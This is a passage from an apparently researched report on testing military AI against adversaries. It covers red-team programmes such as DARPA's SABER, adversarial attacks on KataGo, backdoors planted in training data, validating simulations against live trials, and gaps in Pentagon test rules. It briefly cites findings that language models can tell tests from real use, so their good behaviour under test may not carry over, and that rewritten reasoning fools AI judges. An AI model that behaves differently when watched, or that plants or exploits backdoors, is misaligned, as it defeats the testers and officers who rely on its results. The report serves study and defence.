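A team that knows little might watch the eight boats from a fishing vessel and see only where they go. A better-informed team could run a copy of the aid and feed it any reports they like, much as the Go attackers could with KataGo. The best-informed team would also have the code, the model's parameters and the training records. Testers often call these three levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

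SABER, a DARPA programme that tests military AI under attack, leans towards a red team that is informed about its targets. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that the red team would start receiving details of the vehicles when the programme launched.

Time matters because attacking teams try the obvious attacks first. A team with one afternoon will probably jam the boat nearest the harbour. Given three months and a copy of the aid, the same team might find that delaying boats 2 and 7 by eleven minutes each does far more damage than silencing either.

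Allowing the red team to adapt may matter most. If it has to repeat its old attack after the navy repairs the aid, the test checks little beyond that repair. In the Go experiments, every program in the table would have passed such a test.

Recorded attacks are still useful for checking that old faults haven't returned. According to Rozouvan, Dee and White in *Ukraine shares lessons learned at NATO unmanned exercises*, the captain who led the defenders against Ukraine's red team at REPMUS 2025 said it was important to record actions so that they could be reproduced. Replaying those attacks a year later would take little effort, but it would not show what the same Ukrainians would do after seeing the new defence.

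### When the red team fails

A red team can show that the aid has a flaw by breaking it once. If the team fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the aid may be sound, or the team may have been unlucky, short of time or not very good.

Suppose the testers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the aid has a flaw an opponent could use. A red team with a week and no copy of the aid would find such a flaw, if there is one, 30 per cent of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 41 per cent (0.35/0.85). A team with six months and a copy might find the flaw 90 per cent of the time, and if it found nothing, the chance would fall to 9 per cent.

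A failed attack can mislead testers, as Tseng and colleagues found. In three of their nine rounds, the attacker did fairly badly against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat. A tester who stopped after one of those rounds might have thought that the defence worked. But the last attacker beat every version, including those three, so they concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

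Testers can measure how good a red team is by planting 20 known flaws in a copy of the aid and counting how many the team finds. If it finds only six, its failure to break the real aid is weak evidence that the aid is sound. Even that count may overstate the team's skill, because testers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

A red team's successful attack also needs checking. A team that rewrites the aid's software from inside the shore station will make it fail, but if no smuggler could get into the station, the test shows only that the aid depends on the station's physical security. The report of a successful attack should therefore list what the team knew, what equipment it used and how many attempts it made.

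### Would a smuggler get enough tries?

KataGo's attackers had advantages that a smuggler lacks. They could play as often as they liked against an opponent that never changed, and they could lose without consequence. The ring attacker trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on military AI in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the AI's inner workings. Such results may not carry over to military operations. DARPA's *SABER* adds that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

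The smuggler's chance of finding a pattern that works depends heavily on how many tries he gets. If 1 per cent of patterns work and he tries a random one each night, he has about a 5 per cent chance of finding one that works in five nights. He may lose a boat each time he fails, so he is unlikely to keep going for the 100 nights he would need on average.

But if the opponent obtains a copy of the aid, perhaps from a captured boat or by buying the same commercial software, he can try 1,000 patterns on a computer instead of searching at sea. At least one will almost certainly work in simulation, and he can then take it to sea.

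An opponent who can't get a copy of the system may be able to prepare an attack using a similar one. The ring attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against one Go program it had never played and 3.5 per cent against another. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy by studying its games and used it more successfully without a computer's help. The researcher won more than 90 per cent of games against a KataGo program that a stranger was running online, and also beat Leela Zero, one of the two programs the attacker had rarely beaten.

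The sea is less predictable than a Go board, so a pattern that fools the aid on a computer may fail in different weather or from a different distance. But even if the pattern works only 60 per cent of the time, an aid that failed 1 per cent of the time in the random test would fail 60 times as often against an opponent who uses it.

The objection therefore holds if a smuggler has to learn everything at sea, but is much weaker if the smuggler can practise elsewhere. A navy could run two red teams, one with a copy of the aid and one without. Comparing their results would show how much it is worth spending to keep the software secret.

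### Faults planted in the training data

An opponent can also act before the aid is built, for example by altering the training records so that the aid learns to treat any vessel with one rare feature as harmless. Engineers call such a hidden fault a backdoor and the feature its trigger. The aid behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this. If the trigger occurs by chance in one patrol in 100,000, a test of 10,000 patrols has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time will make about 500 mistakes in those patrols, so one more would be hard to notice. The smuggler, however, can make sure the trigger is present every time he sails.

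A backdoor is harder to notice than clumsier tampering because it leaves the aid's score on clean test records almost unchanged. Mislabelling a large share of the smuggling runs at random, for example, would make the aid worse at finding smugglers in general, which should lower that score.

Adaptive stress testing could also miss a backdoor, because it favours likely failures and a trigger is very unlikely to appear unless someone uses it deliberately. Testers could set the search to account for the probability of weather and breakdowns but not of the opponent's choices. Even then, it could find the backdoor only if those choices included the feature that triggers it.

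In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his slides presenting the programme to bidders, Bastian (2025) marks several places where an opponent could tamper, including the scene the sensors record, the database that stores the recordings, and the model itself. Checking only the database would therefore miss tampering with the scene or the model.

Testers can keep some test records that the supplier has never handled, and note the source of every batch of training data. They can also retrain the aid several times, leaving out a different source each time. If omitting one source changes the ranking of a small group of vessels and little else, someone should examine that source closely. These checks don't prove that an aid is free of faults, because a fault that came in through several sources might survive every retraining.

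### SABER

DARPA planned SABER as a 24-month programme with two exercises of nine months each. In one, a red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at scouting and strike missions. The team may combine physical tricks, hacking, radio attacks and inputs designed to fool the AI. Each exercise includes four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the red team can learn from one and adapt for the next.

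SABER covers radio attacks only if they make the AI itself go wrong, so simply cutting a link is out of scope. It will therefore be more useful for studying faked positions than boats that stop transmitting. It also tests vehicles rather than software that advises officers.

Bastian, who managed the programme, defined the red team's effectiveness as:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add to 1. The target is to raise R by 20 per cent over the first experiment by month 6, with a further goal of 40 per cent by month 9.

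A higher R does not necessarily mean a more damaging attack. Suppose the red team slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 12, so P is 0.6, while T is 0.5 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 3/1.4, or 2.14. If the team later does the same damage in half the time at half the cost, R rises to 3, and the team has met the 40 per cent goal. Cheaper attacks are a danger because more opponents can afford them, but readers need to see P, T and C separately to know what changed.

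The formula for the drone exercise has a worse problem, because taken literally it penalises the red team for doing well. The slides define P there as the mission failure rate divided by the success rate, so a more damaging attack raises P and lowers R. Replacing the failure rate with the success rate under attack would fix this, and DARPA may have done so since.

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest tools will be more effective than one without them. But the targets compare the team with its own first experiment, and by month 9 the team will also know the vehicle better. Adding a second team with the same practice but without the new tools would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of practice.

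Contracts followed in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems, dated 1 February. A BidPulsar notice gives the same date for a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

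As of early October 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results. If the exercises began no earlier than the February contracts, the first could not finish before November. The slides also allow for classified work, so the public may never see the details.

### How long a result lasts

A test with random breakdowns stays valid as long as the boats, the software and the traffic stay the same, because random breakdowns don't adapt. An opponent can change a jammer, and a test against the old version may then be out of date.

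Within about five months, the developers of the Go program KataGo had stopped the original ring attacker from winning. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker so that it could win again, using the equivalent of 1,155 days on one graphics processor, or less than two weeks on 100. In February 2024 the developers added examples of newer attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker again, and it won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version.

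The war in Ukraine would be the best place to measure the same cycle for radio links and satellite navigation. A tester would need to record the time from a countermeasure's first use until a jammer first defeats it, separately for control links and navigation. The data would have to include countermeasures that still work, because averaging only those that have already failed would underestimate how long countermeasures last.

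The length of that cycle determines how useful a test is. Suppose half of the countermeasures still working fail every three months. A countermeasure that passes a test in January then has a 25 per cent chance of still working when the boats arrive in July, and about a 6 per cent chance the following January. If the cycle takes a year instead of three months, the chances are 71 and 50 per cent.

Under the shorter cycle, if a buyer takes a year to approve a boat, most of its protection will no longer work by then. The navy would do better to test how quickly the supplier can repair the aid after a new attack. It could let a red team break the aid, time the repair, and then let the team try again. If an opponent needs three months to develop a new attack, a supplier that can make repairs in two weeks would keep up, but one that needs six months would always be behind, even if its boat had passed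 the original test with a better score.

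## When does a simulated result carry over to real operations?

Suppose the patrol's supplier runs 10,000 simulated patrols with two of the eight boats silent, and the aid picks the right vessel in 80 per cent of them. Chance alone could shift that figure by less than one percentage point, but the figure only measures how the aid performs in simulation. To learn whether it performs as well at sea, the navy has to run some of the same patrols live, with a hired boat playing the smuggler, and compare the live and simulated results.

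Each live patrol needs to be compared with a simulated patrol that has the same jammer, waves, silent boats and number of vessels. Otherwise, the comparison can mislead. For example, if the navy goes out only on calm days while the simulator includes storms, both success rates could be 80 per cent even though the simulator is far too optimistic about calm days.

### Twenty live patrols

The navy runs 20 matched patrols and the aid succeeds in 13, or 65 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the live success rate runs from about 41 to 85 per cent. This includes the simulated rate of 80 per cent, so the supplier can truthfully say that the live results are consistent with the simulation. But they are also consistent with a simulator that overstates the success rate by 15 or even 35 percentage points.

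Twenty live patrols were unlikely to show whether the simulator's 80 per cent success rate was too high. The confidence interval would exclude 80 per cent only if the aid succeeded in 11 patrols or fewer. If its true live rate is 65 per cent, that happens only about 24 per cent of the time, so the trial would miss a 15-point overestimate about three times in four. The navy would need around 70 live patrols for a four in five chance of detecting an overestimate of that size.

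The navy can learn more from the same 20 patrols by measuring more than whether each one succeeded. Suppose it records how long boats were out of contact and finds that outages lasted three minutes longer on average in the real patrols than in the matching simulated ones, with a standard deviation of four minutes in the differences. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference is 1.1 to 4.9 minutes. That is enough to show that the simulator makes outages too short, which gives the developers a specific fault to investigate.

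### The American manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out the US rules for such comparisons. It covers simulations whose results are used in place of required live data in live-fire tests and in operational tests, which check whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Testers must list in advance which measures they will compare and which conditions they will vary. They must also describe the conditions they won't vary but that could matter, because a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others. They must justify the number of runs with a calculation made beforehand.

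A validated simulation still needs accreditation before anyone can use its results. A separate authority, normally the service's operational test agency, accredits the simulation for one stated purpose, against criteria that authority set at the start. For major programmes, accreditation must come before the runs whose results will be used, unless the Pentagon's director of operational testing grants a waiver.

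Under the manual, testers may not validate a simulation with data used to build, fit or train it. If the supplier sees the 13 successes in 20 patrols and lengthens the simulated outages until the simulator also predicts 65 per cent, the match doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. The supplier could adjust the simulator using ten of the patrols and check it against the other ten, but the check would be very weak. Seven successes in ten, for example, would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 93 per cent.

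The Department of Defense also distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as runs accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which more runs do not reduce. Systematic uncertainty can come from a wrong assumption about radio waves, for example. The supplier's 10,000 patrols nearly eliminated the statistical uncertainty but left the systematic uncertainty unchanged.

### Where live data run out

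A simulator needs a separate check in each region where the navy plans to rely on it:

| Condition | Simulator predicts | Live successes | 95% interval for the live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boats reporting, calm sea | 95% | 19 of 20 | 75 to 99.9% |
| Two boats silent, calm sea | 80% | 13 of 20 | 41 to 85% |
| Four boats silent, four-metre waves | 50% | 1 of 3 | 1 to 91% |
| Four boats silent, four-metre waves, ferry crossing | 30% | Not attempted | 0 to 100% |

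The last row of the table has the least evidence, yet it covers the conditions for which the navy most wants a simulator. If four-metre waves come on one day in fifty, collecting 20 live patrols in them would take nearly three years, and no responsible officer would send boats with impaired sensing in front of a real ferry to get the data. Navies simulate conditions that are rare, dangerous or expensive to reproduce, or that require enemy equipment they don't have, and the same obstacles prevent them from checking the simulation against live results.

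One of several partial remedies the Department of Defense suggests is to vary a doubtful assumption and see how much the result changes. If the 50 per cent in the third row stays between 45 and 55 under every plausible model of waves, errors in modelling the waves matter little. If it ranges from 20 to 70, the navy should report that range instead of 50.

Testers can also validate the parts and their connections separately, for example by checking the radios in a laboratory and the boats' steering in rough water without jamming. Separate tests can miss a problem that appears only when conditions combine, such as a boat rolling so far that its antenna points away from the shore just as the jammer starts.

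The third remedy is to extend the live data with a well-established physical law, which works only where that law applies. If the navy checks the free-space formula at 5 and 10 km but the simulator applies it at 20 km, where reflections from the water may weaken the signal more than the formula predicts, the simulated signal could be four times too strong.

Where no live data exist, the Department requires testers to present the limitations along with the results, and it accepts that the lack of data may prevent accreditation. A simulation can still reveal faults without live data. If a simulated patrol shows the aid sending two boats to the same spot, an engineer can find the cause in the code and confirm it without waiting for a storm. But no single inspection can confirm a failure rate, for example that the aid fails in 50 per cent of storms rather than 80.

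### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) is a rare public example of software moving from simulation to real flight. In August 2020, AI programs fought one another in simulated F-16 fighters, and the winner then beat an experienced pilot, also in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the competing teams, describes the simulation as high-fidelity and built on a model of how an F-16 flies.

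In December 2022, software from four teams controlled a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by one of the four teams, describes one such difference. The AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. Pilots suggested limiting its closing speed based on its distance from the target, and the engineers added that limit to the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. A simulator that rewards hits may not penalise an approach that pilots would consider reckless, so more simulated fights under the old scoring might never have exposed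 the problem.

Other changes were larger. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported that engineers retrained the AI daily and updated the aircraft's flight control laws overnight.

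That is a good way to find and repair faults, but the 21 flights are hard to use as validation because they did not all test the same program. If the software changed after every flight, the final version may have flown only once, and everything learned earlier had already gone into building it.

The last stage was a dogfight with a crewed F-16 in September 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) described it as the first of its kind. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Pentagon had not told DefenseScoop who won by the time the outlet published its report. A few months earlier, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said that in DARPA's crewed-against-uncrewed work the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test".

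Shield AI reports that its software was expected to score a kill in more than 90 per cent of the fights it started on the offensive, and to die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. The company published no live scores to compare with these targets. That comparison would show how far the simulator could be trusted, and it is also missing from the later L3Harris and Shield AI trial.

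#### What the flights left out

The X-62A also had a safety system that an aircraft in service might lack. The Air Current reported that the system monitors more than 200 limits, and near any of them it disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a pilot. Edwards Air Force Base stated that the pilots aboard never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the automatic system could have intervened without anyone touching the switch, so the result reflects the AI and its safety system together.

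The X-62A flights provide little evidence about jamming and false data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, notes that they did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore couldn't show what the AI would do if its radar lost the other aircraft or showed it in the wrong place.

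In a newer trial on the same aircraft, the X-62A, Lockheed Martin and students of the Air Force's test pilot school flew software that the company had trained to evade missiles in billions of simulated missions. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the company's claim that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". The company also said its engineers refined the simulation to match the flights and sent updates to the aircraft within hours, so the same flight data may have been used both to adjust the simulation and to show that its results transferred.

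The Aviationist could not tell whether the team repeatedly flew and retrained the AI or went through the stages once. If the team repeated the cycle, the later test points would partly measure how well the engineers had fitted the software to the earlier ones. The students also tested algorithms that track how closely the AI's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. If Lockheed Martin released those measurements for the last version alone, readers could judge the claim.

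In its follow-on programme, AIR, DARPA plans air combat with several AI-controlled aircraft, incomplete observations and uncertainty, which should come closer to the patrol's problems. The programme will use a fleet of modified F-16s, one of which was flying autonomy tests in Florida in June 2026, according to DARPA.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The case shows how automatic classification can go wrong when links, data and surroundings all differ from what its designers expected. Patriot's older automation followed rules that engineers had written, so the case provides no evidence about problems specific to machine learning.

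*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. As the Tornado descended towards its base, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles in use worldwide, not on the particular threat from Iraq. The Tornado also did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its own equipment had a fault unknown to the crew.

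The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another unit. They had about a minute to decide, with little information about the wider air traffic. The inquiry thought that more information would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, or at least to wait.

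The battery had an ambiguous track, no transponder reply, and nobody to ask. The missing reply was equally consistent with a missile and with a friendly aircraft whose transponder was broken. A tester who had simulated missing replies only for enemy missiles would have taught the crew that a missing reply always meant an enemy missile.

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the friendly-fire incidents together. It found that the identification system had performed poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The armed forces had not fixed the fault after those exercises revealed it, and even a perfectly validated simulator would not have changed that.

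The task force also described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

A change in the ratio of missiles to friendly flights can make a system's alarms less reliable even if its error rate is the same as in testing. Suppose a classifier catches every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a test with 100 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be real. With nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it would produce about four false alarms, nearly a third of the total. A crew trained in the first setting would have learned to trust the alarms more than they should in the second.

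One accident is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and the task force considered Patriot's defence against missiles a success. Investigators also knew the outcome, which made the warning signs look clearer to them than they had to a crew with a minute to decide.

### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case explains why people should trust a test result outside the test. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims about the system, evidence that bears on them, and an argument that connects the two. For the patrol, the claim might be that the aid picks the right vessel in at least 80 per cent of patrols with two boats silent. The evidence is the 10,000 simulated patrols. The argument is that the simulated sea behaves enough like the real one, and the result of 13 successes in 20 failed to support it.

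Their concern is with AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, keep a memory, use tools such as databases and sensors, and hand tasks to other agents. They collected 240 documented test practices from 26 publications, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice takes for granted. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them:

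| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Similar cases can share one test | Moving two units looks like the same kind of action, but one move exposes the main force |
| Specification | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which boats to question |
| Specification | The connected systems are fixed | An ally's agent joins after the test |
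| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of the same process | Each step feeds the next, so an early difference grows |
| Stability | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory fills up while its software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities on its own |
| Composition | Tests of the parts reveal how the whole will behave | Three sound plans assume three different timetables |
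| Supervision | A person can notice trouble and intervene | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

The fifth row is perhaps the most awkward for a navy. Suppose the patrol's agent guesses on Monday that a trawler is harmless and stores the guess in its memory. By Thursday a new officer is on duty, and the display no longer distinguishes the guess from a sighting. Nobody has altered the software, so nothing prompts a new test, even though the agent's memory has changed since it passed the last one.

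Combining agents can also create faults that none of them has alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two AI models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that some AI models can tell a test from real use. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not continue in real operations.

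#### How strong is the case against current tests?

Richard and colleagues reasoned from how agents are built and how published methods work, without running an agent through those methods to see whether they failed. They interviewed about a dozen experts chosen through personal contacts, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Their work is therefore a good list of things to check, but weaker evidence of how often tested agents will fail.

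A sceptic could add that human staff break the same assumptions. A staff officer remembers what happened last week, delegates, reorders priorities and never does a job the same way twice. Armed forces manage without a repeatable test of each officer by relying on training, a record of past work and somebody who answers for mistakes.

The comparison with human officers supports the case for agents less than it seems to, because eight copies of one agent may all make the same mistake at the same time, while officers on eight ships make different ones. Richard and colleagues recommend buying from more than one supplier for this reason. The sceptic is right, though, that an agent's record in service could become part of the evidence, and Richard and colleagues' own proposals depend on collecting such a record.

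#### Narrower claims

They conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "the agent is reliable", but that four kinds of narrower claim could be supported if the methods behind them mature.

The agent might be fit for one bounded mission, such as ranking vessels for the patrol to inspect along this coast while at least six boats are reporting. Makers of driverless cars already state which weather, roads and speeds they designed a car for. An opponent's tricks are much harder to list than types of road, so the limits of the agent's mission would be less certain.

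A second claim is about how the agent reached its answer. An agent can name the right vessel by luck after reading a stale report and misusing a tool, but it won't keep being right that way. Testers can record every step and check for such errors. Having another AI model check the steps is cheap but risky. Richard and colleagues cite work in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

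Testers can also claim that certain actions are blocked. A separate program checks each action against a fixed rule before the action takes effect. For example, it could stop any order that sends the patrol ship more than 30 miles out without an officer's approval. This method suits limits that engineers can write down exactly, but works poorly for sensible but imprecise orders such as "Don't leave the harbour exposed."

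The last claim is that small effects mean little unless the tester knows how much results vary between identical runs. If the agent gets the same briefing 100 times and recommends the same vessel in 92 runs, the tester can report that figure and watch for changes from it. In one cited review, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

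None of the four claims covers supervision. Richard and colleagues left it for later work because it requires experiments with people, and because the agent's performance must be measured before anyone can judge whether an officer trusts it too much.

#### Evidence with an expiry date

Because an agent changes in use, one proposal is to keep reviewing the decision to field it. Evidence would expire under stated conditions, and a named person or office would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. For the patrol, the approval might lapse after 90 days, or as soon as anyone changes the model, adds a tool or connects another system.

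A change in the agent's own behaviour could also end the approval. The navy could keep a frozen copy of the agent that passed and regularly give it a sample of the live agent's inputs. If the original agent disagreed with itself in 8 per cent of repeated runs, disagreement of 9 per cent between the live agent and the copy would mean little, but 30 per cent would call for an investigation. Even that much disagreement wouldn't prove a fault, because the live agent may have learned useful things about local shipping. Richard and colleagues leave open how much change should trigger a new test.

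An approval with an expiry date also needs a plan for what happens when it expires. If it lapses halfway through a smuggling alert, the officer could switch to a simpler aid that the navy has already tested, or keep using the agent with its owner's written consent. Without a plan, somebody will probably extend the date repeatedly.

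## What do official rules require, and where do they stop?

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American rules for the final tests of military AI. Besides operational tests, it covers live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives an attack. For AI, a live-fire test may involve no shooting, because the manual also counts tampering with data as an attack.

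### What testers must do

Developers and testers share one set of test data, but testers must also keep an independent set that developers never see. The two sets may not have any records in common. The independent set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike the training data. For the patrol, the navy might save reports from another season, including some false positions, and use them to test only the finished aid. If the supplier learned the score after every retraining and kept the best-scoring version, the set would no longer be independent. The manual also calls for the set to grow over time, which reduces this problem.

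Live-fire tests must cover four kinds of attack:

| Attack | What it means | Example on the patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampering with the data used to train or test the model | Labelling smuggling runs as fishing trips |
| Evasion | Deceiving the working system | Steering a smuggler's boat like a trawler |
| Interrogation | Questioning the system to learn about it | Feeding invented reports to a captured copy of the aid |
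| Extraction | Stealing the model or its training data | Rebuilding the aid from thousands of its answers |

Security researchers usually use the last definition. The manual's glossary instead defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which describes ordinary analysis rather than an attack. A supplier who followed the glossary literally could meet the requirement without testing for theft.

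None of the four attacks covers a link that goes silent. For that case, the manual requires testers to combine the live system with simulation so that they can safely explore failures and performance in "degraded states". It does not define how degraded those states must be, and it leaves each test agency to decide how much testing is adequate. A navy could therefore claim to have followed the rule whether it cut the link to one boat for a minute or to six boats for an hour.

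Testers must also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for. The experiments on explanations suggest that asking officers whether they understand the aid is not enough. A tester could pause a patrol just after four boats go silent, ask the officer which vessel the aid will recommend next, then resume the patrol and compare the answer with the aid's recommendation.

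### What the exclusion means

The manual focuses on supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", which the department plans to add as procedures for them develop.

The Department of War does not appear to have updated the manual yet. In July 2026, its official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the December 2024 version without changes. The department had updated other test rules in the meantime, for example with *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in February.

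The exclusion removes many of the systems in the experiments and trials described so far. Language-model advisers are generative AI, and AGAMOTTO's planning mode uses reinforcement learning. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense has a separate directive that requires realistic testing, but it does not cover unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons:

| System | AI testing manual | Directive on autonomous weapons |
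|---|---|---|
| Aid ashore that ranks vessels by supervised learning | Applies | Does not apply |
| Language model that advises the officer | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Unarmed boat steered by reinforcement learning | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Armed boat that selects targets by reinforcement learning | Does not apply | Applies |

General requirements for operational testing can still apply to a system outside both rules. But neither rule would require anyone to withhold test data from the system's developers, try to poison the system, or check whether officers can predict its behavior.

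The exclusion is defensible. A tester can mark a vessel classifier against known answers, but two good officers may disagree about whether a written plan is sound. Requiring an immature test could also give commanders false confidence in a system that passed, because the official approval would mean very little.

That argument supports a narrower exclusion than the one in the manual. A tester can cut off four boats' reports to a language model as easily as to a classifier, and can keep test briefings secret from the language model's developers. The manual also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to run on smaller hardware. Li and colleagues found that compression sharply reduced how often small language models complied with the law of war, but the manual excludes those models.

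The manual tells testers to consider every model in a system and their combined results, but it does not explain what to do when one of those models is excluded. Suppose the patrol's aid identifies vessels with a supervised model, then uses a language model to write the recommendation. If the navy tested only the supervised model, it could miss cases where the language model turned a correct identification into bad advice.

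### Guidance and requirements

In 2025 the Department of Defense published guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The guidebook on autonomous systems deals more directly with contested conditions, and its scope includes high-intensity combat. In it, the department recommends adversarial testing, automated searches for the limits of performance, and runtime assurance, in which a separate program monitors the system and intervenes when it approaches a limit. The X-62A's safety system worked in a similar way. The department also warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too vague to test.

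The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends involving testers early, partly because developers retrain models so often. It leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to future editions. As of June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no later edition.

Therefore, none of the four documents fully covers a language-model adviser. The manual excludes generative AI, the weapons directive applies only to weapons, and the guidebook on autonomous systems leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. The AI guidebook's general advice still applies to the adviser, but detailed advice on generative AI is not yet available.

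A programme manager can also ignore guidance. The guidebook on autonomous systems states that it "is not a directive", so a manager can skip the adversarial testing it recommends without permission. But skipping the manual's poisoning test requires approval from the Pentagon's operational test office if the system is on that office's oversight list. A buyer can make guidance binding by writing it into the contract, for instance with a term that withholds payment until a red team has attacked the aid for three months.

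### Who checks

The Pentagon's operational test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges independently whether new weapons are fit for troops to use. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported these figures:

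| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered, 45 in September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8, with 45 posts |

The last row is only a rough guide to workload, because not everyone in the office oversees programmes. It also omits contractors. Hegseth ordered the office to end contractor support within seven days. Programmes left the list for several reasons, including completed tests, cancellations and mergers, so the cuts did not cause the whole fall in the number of programmes.

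Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, often outside their background, and that the office lacked expertise, particularly in electronic warfare. An office without that expertise may not notice that a supplier used an old jammer or tested only one frequency. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but did not identify a case where this had happened.

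In February 2026 the office also oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for developing and fielding new equipment. Some staff worried that the armed forces could use such routes to avoid the tests required by law. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. He later explained the department's wider approach to buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument is that troops may be in more danger waiting for new equipment than using equipment that has had less testing. This argument is strong for jamming, where a countermeasure can become useless before a long approval process ends.

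Cutting the test office may not make tests faster, because programmes could wait longer if each person must review twice as many test plans. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quoted GAO's milder finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight".

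### Missing equipment

More staff would not solve every problem, because testers also lack equipment. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E called for significant and sustained investment in test facilities, including ones that can imitate threats using AI and the electromagnetic spectrum. The chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists several needs that bear directly on tests under jamming:

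| Needed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
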